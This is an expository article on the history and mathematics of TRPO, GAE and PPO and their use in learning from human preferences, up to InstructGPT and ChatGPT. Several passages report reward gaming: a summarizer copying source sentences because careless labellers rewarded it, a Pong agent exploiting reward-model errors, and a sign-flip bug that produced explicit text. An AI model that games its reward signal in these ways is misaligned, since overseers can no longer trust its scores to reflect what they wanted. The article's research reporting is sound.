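# TRPO, GAE and PPO: from simulated robots at Berkeley to reinforcement learning from human feedback

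## TRPO and GAE at Berkeley

In 2015, John Schulman and four colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and generalized advantage estimation (GAE), two methods for training neural networks by trial and error. They tested them mainly on simulated robots. Training a chatbot poses much the same problem as training a robot to walk, because a chatbot picks one token (a word or piece of a word) after another, and a person's rating of the finished answer reveals little about which choices led to it. OpenAI later trained its language models on human ratings with PPO, a method derived from TRPO that usually uses GAE's estimates.

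### Policies, rewards and advantages

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. At each step an agent observes the current state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. In the Berkeley work a neural network computes those probabilities, and training adjusts the network's parameters to increase the expected total reward. For a walking robot, the state is the joint positions and velocities, the actions are torques, and the reward is mostly forward speed. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

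Suppose a robot can take a long stride or a short one, and its policy picks each half the time. It collects an average of 8 points of reward after a long stride and 4 after a short one. The value of the state is the average total reward from there on under the policy, which is 6. The advantage of an action is how much better it turns out than the policy's average behaviour in that state, so the long stride has an advantage of +2 and the short one −2. The robot has to estimate these numbers, often with a second network, called the value function or critic, which is trained to predict the reward still to come.

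A policy gradient is a direction of change in the policy's parameters that raises expected reward. To estimate it, the programmer runs the policy for a while, estimates the advantage of every action it took, and computes

gradient ≈ average over episodes of Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) · Âₜ

where π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability of the action at step t and Âₜ its estimated advantage. A step in that direction makes better-than-average actions more likely and the others less likely. The formula contains no model of the robot's physics, which drops out in the derivation. It also works with the raw reward in place of the advantage, but less well: in the example both strides would then get a push upward, of 8 and of 4, and only the difference between them, over many samples, would teach the policy anything.

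KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. If the robot's policy shifts from 50–50 to 60–40 in favour of the long stride, the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

By 2015, policy gradient methods were old and had a poor reputation, mainly for two reasons. First, their gradient estimates are noisy, because the reward that follows an action also depends on everything the agent does afterwards, and the noise grows with the length of the episode. Second, the gradient gives a direction for the update but not a safe step size. This matters more for a policy than for a classifier, whose training data stays the same after a bad update. A policy collects its own data, so after one bad update a robot may keep falling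 over and collect little useful data for the next. *Optimizing Expectations* (Schulman, 2016) adds that a step size that suits the start of training rarely suits all of it, since the states and rewards keep changing. The thesis also acknowledges that Mnih and colleagues had just obtained state-of-the-art results on large control tasks with a plain policy gradient, though they used an extremely large number of samples. Plain policy gradients could therefore work, and the argument for TRPO and GAE is that they are more reliable and need fewer samples.

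### The Berkeley group

*Optimizing Expectations* is Schulman's doctoral thesis. Schulman joined Berkeley's neuroscience programme, then switched to computer science, with Pieter Abbeel as adviser. Sergey Levine and Philipp Moritz were the closest collaborators on the main work, and Michael Jordan, the remaining co-author of both papers, also sat on the thesis committee. Schulman recalls that when the work began, in 2013, no textbook on reinforcement learning gave much space to neural networks. Deep learning had just transformed speech and image recognition, and Schulman began the thesis convinced that it would also transform reinforcement learning.

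The results were published in two papers. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) addressed the step size, and *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) the noise.

People often credit both papers to BAIR, the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research Lab, but the papers list the authors' affiliation as the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences, and the lab's name probably came later. The name was in use by 11 October 2016, when Huawei (2016) announced a million-dollar research partnership with the lab. Mobile Europe's *Huawei hands Berkley $1m for joint AI research* called the lab "newly-formed". Later that year, Abbeel and Schulman's slides for a conference tutorial, *Deep Reinforcement Learning through Policy Optimization*, carried the names of both OpenAI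 and the Berkeley AI Research Lab.

### Trust region policy optimization

TRPO starts from an exact identity, for which Schulman and colleagues cite Sham Kakade and John Langford's work of 2002. Write η for a policy's expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Then

η(new) = η(old) + Σₛ ρ_new(s) Σₐ π_new(a|s) · A_old(s,a)

Here ρ_new(s) is how often the new policy visits state s (discounted in the same way), and A_old is the advantage measured under the old policy. If the new policy favours actions with a positive advantage in every state it visits, it must be better. But ρ_new is unknown before the new policy runs, and the only available data come from the old one.

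So TRPO optimizes a surrogate objective, L, which is the same formula with ρ_old in place of ρ_new. In the two-stride example, a move from 50–50 to 60–40 contributes 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, weighted by how often the old policy reached that state. If longer strides carry the robot onto rough ground that it seldom met before, L does not include the effect. This doesn't matter for very small changes, because L and η have the same value and the same slope at the old policy. The difficulty is knowing how far the policy can change before L stops being a good approximation of η.

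Kakade and Langford had studied updates that mix the old policy with a better one, using the better one a fraction α of the time. They proved that the true reward falls short of the surrogate L by at most a constant times α². But neural-network policies aren't mixtures of this kind. Schulman and colleagues extended the bound to any pair of policies by letting α stand for the largest difference between them in any state, measured by total variation distance. (A move from 50–50 to 60–40 is a distance of 0.1.) In one of their two proofs, both policies use the same random numbers, so that they choose differently at most a fraction α of the time. L already accounts for the first disagreement, so its error comes only from runs in which the policies disagree at least twice, and the chance of that scales with α².

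Since the square of the total variation distance never exceeds the KL divergence, the result becomes

η(new) ≥ L(new) − C · KLmax(old, new), with C = 4εγ/(1−γ)²

where ε is the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any state, and KLmax is the KL divergence in the state where the two policies differ most. At the old policy both sides are equal. An algorithm that keeps maximizing the right-hand side can therefore never make the policy worse.

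It would also make hardly any progress. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600. A change of 0.01 nats then incurs a penalty of 396, while the paper's inequalities cap the resulting gain in L at 20. The bound can guarantee an improvement only if the change is below roughly 0.000026 nats. In the two-stride example, that limit corresponds to moving from 50 per cent to about 50.4.

TRPO keeps the shape of this result and drops the constant. Each round goes as follows:

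1. Run the current policy and record states, actions and the rewards that followed.
2. Estimate L from those samples. Each action's estimated worth gets multiplied by the probability ratio, the new policy's probability of that action divided by the old policy's.
3. Maximize L subject to a hard limit δ on the KL divergence, averaged over the states in the sample. This limit is the trust region. The paper set δ to 0.01 in all its experiments, which in the two-stride example allows a move from 50 per cent to about 57.

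In the third step, TRPO approximates L with a linear function and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. The coefficients of the quadratic form the Fisher information matrix, which has one row and one column for every parameter of the policy. The best direction is the inverse of this matrix times the gradient of L. For the Atari policy, with 33,500 parameters, the matrix would have over a billion entries, so TRPO never constructs it. Instead, it uses the conjugate gradient method, which finds the direction from products of the matrix with single vectors. Ten iterations were enough, and the products could be computed from a tenth of the data. TRPO then calculates the longest step that the quadratic approximation allows and shortens it until the actual L has increased and the actual KL divergence is within δ. According to the paper, without this line search the algorithm occasionally took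 steps that made the policy drastically worse.

Little of the guarantee remains after these substitutions. At 0.01 nats the bound is far below zero, so it does not guarantee improvement. The theorem uses the KL divergence in the worst state, whereas TRPO limits the average, which lets the policy change drastically in states it rarely visits. The theorem also assumes exact advantages, and TRPO has only estimates from samples. (Kakade and Langford did allow for that error; Schulman and colleagues say the same reasoning would carry over but leave it out.) The line search checks L, which only approximates the real reward. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and claim only that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement". They could test just one of the substitutions directly, and the evidence is reassuring but limited. On the toy problem of balancing a pole on a cart, with a policy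 of six parameters, limiting the divergence in the worst state made learning somewhat slower than limiting the average, but the results were otherwise much the same.

The case for TRPO therefore rests on its experiments. The group trained three two-dimensional robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a walker. The rewards were simple, chiefly forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, and the group built nothing about balance or stepping into the policies. In results averaged over five runs, TRPO solved all three tasks and found the best solutions of the methods tested.

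The most telling comparison is with the natural policy gradient, an earlier method of Kakade's that moves in the same direction as TRPO but sets the step length with a fixed coefficient. Even with the best of a range of values for that coefficient, the natural gradient did well only on the cart-pole and the swimmer, and it never produced a hopping or walking gait that made forward progress. The two methods differ in little besides the step length, so this is decent evidence that TRPO's fixed limit on KL divergence is what helped.

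TRPO had mixed results on seven Atari games, which it played from the raw screen image. Schulman and his colleagues collected data in two ways: "single path", which simply plays the game through, and "vine", which rewinds the simulator to a given moment and tries several actions from there. On Breakout, single path scored 10.8 and vine 34.2, against 168 for deep Q-learning, the 2013 method that had made Atari a standard test. On Q*bert, vine scored 7,732.5 against deep Q-learning's 1,952. Single-path TRPO beat deep Q-learning on four of the seven games, though narrowly on some, and UCC-I, which learned from a slow search-based planner, beat both versions of TRPO on every game. Each TRPO score comes from a single run, and Schulman and his colleagues warn that scores vary substantially between runs, so small differences are not meaningful. The results do support the claim that one method, not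 designed for either task, could learn both to control simulated robots and to play video games. In a 2016 benchmark of continuous control, Duan and colleagues found TRPO the best overall of the algorithms they tested, as Schulman notes, though he and Abbeel were among the benchmark's authors.

### Generalized advantage estimation

Single-path TRPO estimated the value of an action by summing all the discounted rewards that followed it. This estimate is correct on average but very noisy, because a stumble two seconds later lowers the estimated value of a good stride. GAE uses the critic to reduce the noise.

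The building block is the one-step residual. Let V(s) be the critic's prediction of the reward still to come from state s. Then

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

which is the reward just received plus the new prediction, minus the old prediction. A positive residual means that things now look better than they did a moment ago. If the critic is exactly right, δₜ is on average equal to the advantage of the action. If the critic is wrong, the error goes straight into the estimate.

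One can also wait longer before trusting the critic. The k-step estimate adds up k actual rewards and uses the critic only for what comes after:

Âₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ)

As k grows the critic matters less and chance matters more. GAE does not pick one k. It takes a weighted average of all of them, with weights (1−λ), (1−λ)λ, (1−λ)λ² and so on, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Most of the terms cancel, and what is left is short:

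Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

An example is an episode of three actions with γ = 1 and a single reward of 1 at the end, as when a person scores a finished answer.

| | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's value beforehand | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Residual δ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With λ = 0 the advantage of the first action is its own residual, 0.1. With λ = 1 it is the sum of all three residuals, 0.5, which equals the final reward minus the first prediction. With λ = 0.95 it is 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.9025 × 0.2, or about 0.47.

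Suppose the critic was wrong about the second state, and its true value was 0.5 rather than 0.6. The first action then achieved nothing, but with λ = 0 it still gets a credit of 0.1, and more data won't fix this as long as the critic's estimate stays wrong. With λ = 1 the 0.6 cancels out, but the first action gets the full 0.5 even if later actions or luck were entirely responsible for the outcome. Such errors average out over many episodes. λ therefore trades bias from a bad critic against noise from everything that happens later. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse, because more samples reduce noise, while bias can lead training to a poor policy however many samples there are.

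Setting the discount γ below 1 also reduces noise, but it biases the estimate even if the critic is perfect, because rewards more than about 1/(1−γ) steps away (100 steps at γ = 0.99) get little weight. A λ below 1 introduces bias only when the critic is inaccurate, which is probably why the best λ in the experiments was much lower than the best γ.

The critic has to learn at the same time as the policy, by predicting the discounted rewards that followed each state. Schulman and colleagues also put a trust region on the critic's updates to keep it from overfitting to the latest batch. The policy has to update first, with the old critic, because a critic that had already fitted the new batch perfectly could make every residual zero and leave no gradient.

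"High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation" tested GAE on harder simulated robots than before, with TRPO updating the policy. The main one was a three-dimensional biped with 10 actuated joints, whose policy mapped 33 numbers describing its body directly to torques. Over nine runs with different random seeds, the best results came with λ between 0.96 and 0.99 and γ between 0.99 and 0.995. After 1,000 updates, the biped ran with a fast, stable gait. Training took 50 million timesteps of 0.01 seconds each, or 5.8 days of simulated time, and ran in about two hours on a 16-core machine. The paper suggested that these numbers made learning on a real robot plausible, provided someone could reset the robot after every fall and keep it from damaging itself.

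The other tasks had five runs per setting and a much coarser search. A four-legged robot learned best with λ = 0.96. For a biped getting up off the floor, 0.96 and 1 did about equally well, so the critic helped as a baseline but the weighting by λ added little. With λ = 0, the estimate relies entirely on the critic after one step, and across the experiments it was too biased to work well.

Schulman and colleagues credit the formula to Kimura and Kobayashi (1998) and Wawrzyński (2009), who had proposed it for agents that update as they go along. They also note that it closely resembles TD(λ), a standard method for learning value functions. They claim as their own the analysis of what γ and λ each do, the extension to methods like TRPO that learn from large batches, and the trust region for the critic.

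In 2016, Schulman acknowledged several unsolved problems. The group had often seen policy gradient methods settle on mediocre behaviour, and reinforcement learning in general struggled with anything that took more than 100 to 1,000 steps to play out. Credit assignment was also still crude. After a tennis player hits a serve, nothing the player does can change where the ball lands, but none of the algorithms in his thesis could make use of that fact.

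## PPO at OpenAI and the first experiments with human preferences

In July 2017 Schulman, by then at OpenAI, and four colleagues published proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler replacement for TRPO, in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). They objected that TRPO was complicated and did not work with two common kinds of neural network, those that use dropout, which switches off random units during training, and those in which the policy and the critic share parameters. Sharing is useful in tasks like Atari, where both have to interpret the same screen image. Schulman and his colleagues wanted a method that was as reliable as TRPO but used only ordinary gradient steps.

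### The clipped objective

The obvious shortcut is to take many gradient steps on TRPO's surrogate objective and leave out the constraint. But nothing then keeps the policy within the range where the surrogate is accurate. A KL penalty could replace the constraint, but no single penalty coefficient suits every problem, or even the whole of one training run. PPO's main version builds the limit into the objective:

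L = average over samples of min( ratio · Â, clip(ratio, 1−ε, 1+ε) · Â )

The ratio is the probability ratio from TRPO, Â is the estimated advantage, and clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. With ε = 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. There are four cases in which the ratio has left it:

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective (the smaller) | Effect of the gradient |
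|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Makes the action more likely |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Makes the action less likely |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

In the first and last rows, the policy has already moved far in the right direction, so the objective is flat and moving further would not increase it. In the two middle rows, the policy has moved in the wrong direction, perhaps as a side effect of updates for other states, and the gradient moves it back. The formula takes the minimum because the clipped term alone would also be flat in the middle rows, leaving no gradient to correct the mistake.

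The policy can keep moving after the objective goes flat for a sample, because other samples push on the same parameters. They can carry that sample's ratio far past 1.2, and the clipped sample provides no gradient to bring it back. Clipping also has no effect on the first step on each batch, because every ratio starts at exactly 1. OpenAI's tutorial page *Proximal Policy Optimization* warns that the new policy can still end up too far from the old one. The accompanying code stops updating on a batch once the average KL divergence passes a threshold.

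Clipping also measures distance differently from TRPO. Suppose a language model gives a token a probability of 1 per cent. At ε = 0.2, the incentive to raise it ends at 1.2 per cent, a KL divergence of only about 0.0002 nats if the other tokens keep their relative shares. For a token at 90 per cent, the incentive to lower it ends at 72 per cent, a divergence of about 0.1 nats, some 500 times as much. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues on such grounds that clipping suits language models badly because it penalizes updates to rare tokens too heavily. This was not a pressing concern in 2017, since Atari games have at most 18 actions, whereas a language model has tens of thousands of tokens.

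### The training loop

PPO alternates between collecting data and learning from it:

1. Several copies of the current policy run in parallel for a fixed number of steps.
2. GAE turns the rewards and the critic's predictions into an advantage for each action. Where the recording stops before the episode does, the critic's last prediction stands in for the rest.
3. The optimizer makes several passes over the batch in small random portions, raising L and improving the critic's predictions. If the two share a network, one objective combines both aims, and it can include a bonus for randomness to keep the policy exploring.
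4. The updated policy becomes the "old" policy for the next round.

In the main robot experiments, each batch held 2,048 timesteps. The optimizer went over it ten times in minibatches of 64, taking 320 small gradient steps where TRPO would take a single large one. GAE used γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95.

### How well PPO worked

Schulman and colleagues first compared different objectives on seven simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds per task and a million timesteps per run. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1.

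| Objective | Average score over 21 runs |
|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | −0.39 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| KL penalty, adaptive coefficient (best setting) | 0.74 |
| KL penalty, fixed coefficient (best setting) | 0.72 |

The adaptive version doubles the penalty coefficient after an update that moves the policy more than 1.5 times the target distance, and halves it after an update that moves the policy less than the target distance divided by 1.5.

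Some limit on the update was clearly necessary with these settings, although the negative score without one comes from a single task, the half-cheetah, where training left the policy worse than random. The evidence for clipping over a KL penalty is much weaker. The best clipping setting scored 0.08 higher than the best penalty, the paper gives no error bars for the difference, and clipping at 0.3 did worse than the best penalties. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) later found that the KL version matched or beat clipping on most of its robot tasks when the policy drew its actions from a beta distribution instead of the usual Gaussian.

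Clipped PPO outperformed tuned versions of TRPO and four other methods on almost all of the seven tasks. It also trained a three-dimensional humanoid to run towards a moving target and to get up off the ground while cubes pelted it.

OpenAI compared PPO on 49 Atari games with A2C, a plain policy gradient method with a critic, and ACER, which also reuses stored experience and corrects for the fact that older policies produced it. PPO learned faster, but ACER finished ahead on more games. PPO had the highest average score across the whole of training on 30 games, against 18 for ACER and one for A2C. On the last 100 episodes, which measure how well the finished policy plays, ACER won 28 games and PPO 19. OpenAI's announcement fairly described PPO as almost matching ACER on Atari while being far simpler to implement, and that simplicity was a large part of the attraction.

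### Was it the clipping?

Three years later, a group mostly at MIT questioned where PPO's advantage over TRPO had come from. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, went through OpenAI's published code and found nine details that the PPO paper mentioned barely or not at all. The code rescaled the rewards, normalized the observations, started the networks from specially scaled weights and sometimes lowered the learning rate during training. It also clipped the critic's updates in the same way as the policy's. None of this is specific to PPO, so the group could add the details to TRPO and remove them from PPO. They trained at least 80 agents for each figure:

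| | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, without the details | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO, without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO, with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO, with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

PPO without the implementation details was no better than TRPO on the walker and only modestly better on the other two tasks. With the details, TRPO beat PPO by a wide margin on the humanoid. Most of the improvement that people had attributed to clipping on these tasks therefore came from the surrounding code.

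Engstrom and colleagues also trained PPO without clipping. It scored considerably lower than standard PPO on the walker (2,867), slightly lower on the hopper (2,371) and no lower on the humanoid (831). Lower learning rates probably explain why it did so much better than the unclipped version in the original paper, which scored −0.39. Engstrom and colleagues tuned their unclipped version separately and arrived at learning rates five to eight times lower than standard PPO's. Small steps can partly substitute for a trust region. The tuning also covered the code-level details, which standard PPO used unchanged, so the comparison somewhat favours the unclipped version.

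The nearest thing to a reply was *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), in which Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues at Google put more than 50 such choices into one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five robot tasks. PPO's objective did best on four tasks and was among the best on the fifth. With each objective at its own best settings, PPO still led on the two hardest tasks. The plain policy gradient did worse on all five, and the group concluded that keeping the new policy close to the old one is crucial for learning from limited data.

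This is good evidence that PPO's objective does something useful, but it doesn't show that PPO beats TRPO, because the comparison didn't include TRPO's objective. Andrychowicz and colleagues also confirmed how much the details matter. Starting the policy's last layer with much smaller weights raised performance on the humanoid by 66 per cent. Some of OpenAI's details turned out to be mistakes, such as clipping the critic's updates, which made results worse at every setting. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that for PPO "the implementation is part of the algorithm".

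### A reward learned from comparisons

All of these experiments used a programmed reward, such as forward speed or a game score. Many goals are hard to program but easy to recognize, and two papers from this period, neither co-written by Schulman, used the new algorithms to pursue such goals.

The first appeared in June 2017, a month before PPO, from researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of an agent at work. The person picked the better clip, called a tie, or declined to judge. A neural network called the reward model then learned to give each moment a reward r̂ that would account for these choices:

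P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σ r̂ over clip 1) / [exp(Σ r̂ over clip 1) + exp(Σ r̂ over clip 2)]

If the rewards in the first clip add up to 3 and those in the second to 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is e³/(e³ + e¹), or 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network to give the choices people made the highest possible probability. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Chess ratings use the same idea, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts each player's chance of winning. Only the difference between the clips' rewards affects the prediction, so the group rescaled the rewards to an average of zero before using them. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

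Three processes ran at the same time: the agent trained against the current reward model, people compared clips of its latest behaviour, and the reward model learned from their answers. The agent's reward therefore kept changing, so Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods, which others had used successfully in that situation. They used TRPO for the robots, with λ = 0.97, and A2C for Atari. They increased TRPO's bonus for randomness, the only setting they had to adjust, because the policy might otherwise explore too little to adapt when the reward changed.

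On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Human answers were half to fully as efficient as answers computed from the true reward. On a four-legged robot they were better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. These results come from single runs, and on two of the tasks an author did the labelling. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent improved substantially on most of the seven games but never got past the first level of Q*bert, where short clips are difficult to judge. At driving in Enduro, it beat an agent trained on the real score because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which the score didn't count.

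In the best-known result, the one-legged hopper learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that the authors made in under an hour. Nobody had written a reward function for backflips, so there was no true reward to compare the result with.

The group also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start, when the agent still behaved at random, but this worked badly. In Pong the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played endless volleys that repeated the same sequence. The policy had moved away from the behaviour the reward model was trained on, and the reward model's predictions were unreliable there. TRPO's surrogate has a similar weakness, but a trust region doesn't prevent this one, because thousands of small updates can still take the policy far from where it started. Christiano and colleagues dealt with the problem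 by asking for new comparisons throughout training.

### PPO on a language model

In 2019 a second OpenAI group applied the method to text and added a direct limit on total drift. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, with 774 million parameters. Labellers saw four continuations of a passage and picked the best, and a reward model learned to predict their choice with the same kind of formula, extended to four options. The group then trained the language model with PPO, using the code from OpenAI's public collection. The reward for a text y written in response to x was

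R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

where r is the reward model's score, π the policy and ρ the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning. (TRPO's identity used the same letter for something else, the frequency of states.) Suppose a text scores r = 2, β is 0.1 and the log ratio is 5, which means that the policy is about 148 times as likely as the reference model to write this text. The reward is then 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.5. Averaged over the policy's own texts, the log ratio is the KL divergence from the reference model, so the deduction is a KL penalty.

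Ziegler and colleagues took the KL penalty in R from Natasha Jaques and her co-authors, who had used it in 2017 with rewards based on music theory and in 2019 for dialogue. It is easy to confuse with PPO's trust region, especially because one variant of PPO also has a KL penalty. That variant measures the distance from the policy just before each update, whereas the penalty in R measures it from a fixed model, so drift adds up across updates. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues let the total reach about 10 nats over a 24-token continuation, or 0.4 nats per token. PPO's first update on the hopper, by comparison, moved the policy about 0.02 nats.

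Another difference is that a trust region affects how training proceeds but not its goal, so the best policy is still the one with the highest reward. The KL penalty changes the goal, and the best policy under R gives each text a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If two texts are equally likely under the reference model and one scores 0.1 higher, then at β = 0.1 the best policy writes it 2.7 times as often as the other.

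Schulman later revised the usual explanation of the trust region. In *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021), Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman argued that the trust region matters because it controls how fast the policy changes, rather than because updates are trustworthy only near the policy that collected the data. They tested this on 16 video games, using deliberately outdated data. Ordinary PPO uses a single "old" policy both to compute the probability ratios and as the centre of the trust region. Their version computed the ratios from the policy that had collected the data and centred the trust region on a more recent one. Its performance held up until the data were about eight rounds old, while ordinary PPO did worse with even a small delay.

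For language models, the fixed reference also helps keep the text coherent and on topic. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty for this and asked labellers to judge only style. When they removed the penalty in a test with an automatic sentiment score, the model produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The penalty also kept the policy close to text that the reward model could score meaningfully. The endless volleys in Pong had arisen because the policy moved outside the range its reward model could score. The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still describes the same arrangement, with a frozen initial model as the reference.

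### Good style, copied summaries

In the style experiments, after 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the untuned model's 88 per cent of the time for positive sentiment and 86 per cent for vivid description. Using 20,000 comparisons brought no clear improvement, and it made no difference whether people labelled throughout training or only at the start.

In summarization, however, the model trained with 60,000 comparisons learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Copied sentences made up 71 per cent of its summaries of Reddit posts and 98 per cent of those of news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by people, by 96 to 4 on Reddit and 84 to 16 on news, but they preferred the output of a trivial program that copied the first three sentences of the source to the model's summaries.

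Copying did make the summaries more accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries per source from each model. They found 26 and 29 of the copying model's accurate, against 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries, which paraphrased and often got the facts wrong. The researchers had told labellers to penalize inaccuracy and had not mentioned copying. But accuracy does not explain why labellers preferred copies to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some labellers were mainly checking for copied text, which is quick to do, and that their quality control had missed it. Two researchers agreed on the best of four texts about 60 per cent of the time, and a researcher and a labeller only about 40 per cent. PPO had raised the score as intended, but the score reflected what labellers rewarded in practice, which was not quite what the researchers wanted.

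Labelling throughout training had made such problems harder to catch in time, because the reward model might already have learned from a careless labeller's answers before the group identified that person. The group planned to switch to working in batches: collect comparisons, train the reward model, freeze it, train the policy, and repeat.

The paper's section on challenges also describes how a change to the code accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to write whatever labellers would rate worst. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug flipped the sign of the KL penalty too, which kept the model's English fluent. The instructions told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model was soon writing nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.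 They suggested a mechanism like the cord that lets any worker on a Toyota assembly line stop production, so that a labeller who saw something wrong could halt the run.

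## InstructGPT and the methods that now compete with PPO

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) repeated OpenAI's summarization experiment with larger models and closer supervision of the labellers, who now agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time. People preferred summaries of Reddit posts by the smaller model trained with human feedback to human-written ones in 61 per cent of cases, against 43 per cent for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate the human-written ones. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to a product.

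### InstructGPT's three stages

The product was GPT-3, a language model with up to 175 billion parameters that OpenAI's customers used through its API. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, which is often different from doing what the text asks. When someone asked it in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote three more story prompts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out to fix this, and called the result InstructGPT. Training had three stages:

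1. About 40 contractors wrote model answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts, most of which the contractors had written themselves.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and a reward model learned to predict the preferred answer in each.
3. PPO trained the model to score well on the reward model, using 31,000 customer prompts and no further human labels. The reward included a KL penalty for drifting from the supervised model.

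The third stage needs four networks in memory at once. The policy writes the answers, the reward model scores them, the reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty, and the critic predicts the reward still to come after each token. For the largest InstructGPT, the policy and the reference model had 175 billion parameters each. The reward model had 6 billion, as did the critic, which started as a copy of it. Ouyang and colleagues found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it a poor starting point for the critic. PPO would also have needed much more computation with a reward model that large.

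InstructGPT made one pass over each batch of 512 answers, in eight optimizer steps, whereas the robot experiments took 320 steps per batch. With so few steps, the policy has little chance to move far from the one that generated the answers, so clipping has little effect.

PPO also made the model worse at some things GPT-3 had done well, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The obvious remedy was a stronger KL penalty, but it cost a lot of reward and never fully restored the scores on the two reading tests that the group used for tuning. Ouyang and colleagues instead mixed ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data into the third stage, a variant they called PPO-ptx:

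objective = average of R over the policy's answers + γ · average of log π(x) over ordinary text

Here R is the reward after the KL penalty, and γ is a weight, unrelated to the discount factor, that OpenAI set to 27.8. PPO-ptx reduced the performance losses on every test and left the labellers' preferences nearly unchanged, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and the two reading tests. OpenAI named this variant InstructGPT.

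### What PPO added to imitation

Labellers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons, and in 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full-sized GPT-3. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

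Imitation alone accounts for part of this, since the supervised model beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 was given a well-chosen prompt. But InstructGPT then beat the supervised model of the same size 73 per cent of the time, so the later stages added a lot. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation and PPO-ptx took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training.

The 73 per cent figure reflects the benefit of both PPO and the extra human data, because the supervised model was not trained on the 33,000 ranked prompts. The experiment doesn't show whether a simpler algorithm could have done as well with the same rankings.

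ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said it trained the model with "the same methods as InstructGPT", with slight differences in data collection. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, then ranked alternative replies. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model and fine-tuned ChatGPT against it with PPO, over several rounds. The announcement's acknowledgements list Schulman first. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT sometimes stated falsehoods with confidence partly because reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". The reward model had learned what trainers preferred, and they could prefer a wrong answer.

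### DPO: no reward model and no sampling

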